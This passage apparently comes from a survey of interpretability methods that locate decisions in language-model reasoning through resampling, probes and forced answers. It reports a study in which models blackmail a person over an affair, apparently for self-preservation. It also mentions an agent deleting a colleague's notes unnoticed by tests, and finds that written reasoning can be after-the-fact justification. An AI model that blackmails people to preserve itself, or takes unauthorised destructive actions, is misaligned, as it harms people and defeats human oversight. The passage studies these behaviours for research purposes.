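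The method needs fewer runs because the second model already encodes information about keys and doors, so this advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The theorem behind the method is fairly weak. For any two policies, the change in log-probability gives the advantages under some reward function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the reward function of the actual task. Bad advice would produce equally definite scores. The program also has to compute the probability of every possible action, which is easy with a handful of moves but not with free text.

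### Which sentence changes the answer?

Bogdan and colleagues resampled the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. The model often writes the same sentence again in other words, which says nothing about what would happen without it. They therefore kept only the reruns in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, as judged by a program that measures similarity between sentences. The importance of sentence S is

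KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations scored highest under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. That makes sense, because the forced answer changes when the model writes the number, even if an earlier plan had made the calculation inevitable.

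One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. This is one too many, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of ending with the right answer falls as it pursues this idea, then jumps at the thirteenth sentence, when it sets out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the jump, because it has not yet done the calculation.

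This precision takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so rerunning it 100 times from each sentence generates roughly 30 million tokens.

Deleting a sentence may also achieve little if the model makes the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the text, and count how many interventions that takes. They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation took only about one to four interventions to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the model went on to do. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, although a reader looking for the motive would have picked the ones about self-preservation.

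Inserting handwritten doubts, or sentences from other runs, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Replacing a sentence with a doubt that the model had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A test with artificial edits can therefore make a real decision point look unimportant.

### Does the written reasoning show where the choice was made?

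Some choices are not made at any single point in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and collected 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the first part of each solution under the same question without the hint. The model ended with the hinted answer more often as the pasted part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

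Other choices may be settled before the reasoning starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes on two models to predict whether they would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored a case where the model went on to call a tool above one where it didn't more than 90% of the time, in all four combinations of model and test set. The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the highest strength, this reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, while a similar push derived from an unrelated task reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. When asked to play a song with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

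This is good evidence that the reasoning can be a justification, but weaker evidence about when the model makes its choice. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so the choice may have changed at any point. The early probe might also be detecting the question rather than a choice, like a probe that detects the colour of the lamp in C1. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe on the same kind of early activations to predict whether a tool is necessary. It then corrects the model by starting its reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", which would be unnecessary if the early signal always matched what the model was going to do.

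Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer after every sentence. Averaged over four kinds of task, the forced answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. When it had to pick one tool from a list, the answer almost never changed. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by only 2%, so much of the later text wasn't needed for the answer. But forced answers can miss a change of approach, as in the binary-digits problem, so their last change may come well after the sentence that led to it.

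*Why2Speak* (2026), however, finds that a model's decision to act or abstain forms late in its reasoning. It probes the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning and at the end, but warns that the last probe may only detect what the model has just written. The findings probably differ partly because the tasks do. The request and the list of tools often make it obvious whether a tool is needed, whereas a decision that depends on the result of a long calculation can't form until the calculation is done.

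### What resampling leaves out

Resampled turns often differ only in wording, which raises the entropy of a turn just as synonyms raise that of a token. If an agent always runs the same search but has ten equally likely ways of phrasing it, the entropy is 2.30 nats even though the agent's action never varies. Averaging per token doesn't remove the problem. Similarity scores don't always help either, since "open the parser" and "open the optimiser" differ by one word and a program may count them as the same. Comparing the effects of turns, such as which file the agent opened or changed, is safer.

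To compare effects, the analyst must be able to reset the environment. Shen and colleagues trained their search agent on a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, where the same query returns the same pages. A live website may have changed by the second attempt, and an agent can't take back an email to try another. The analyst can simulate the recipient's reply, but the measured importance of the email then depends on the simulation.

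Every score also depends on what the task rewards. If the agent deletes a colleague's notes while fixing the bug, and the tests still pass, the deletion counts as routine. The version of BFCL that Chen and colleagues used deducts marks for unnecessary changes to data but not for unnecessary reading, so an agent's choice to look through unrelated files would not count as critical. Similarly, if every sampled run earns zero, no turn counts as critical, even if the agent makes the same fatal mistake each time.

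An analyst can measure outcomes other than the task's reward. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues sorted the final responses into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and measured how each sentence changed the proportions. An analyst could do the same for deleted files or private data, provided they think of them beforehand.
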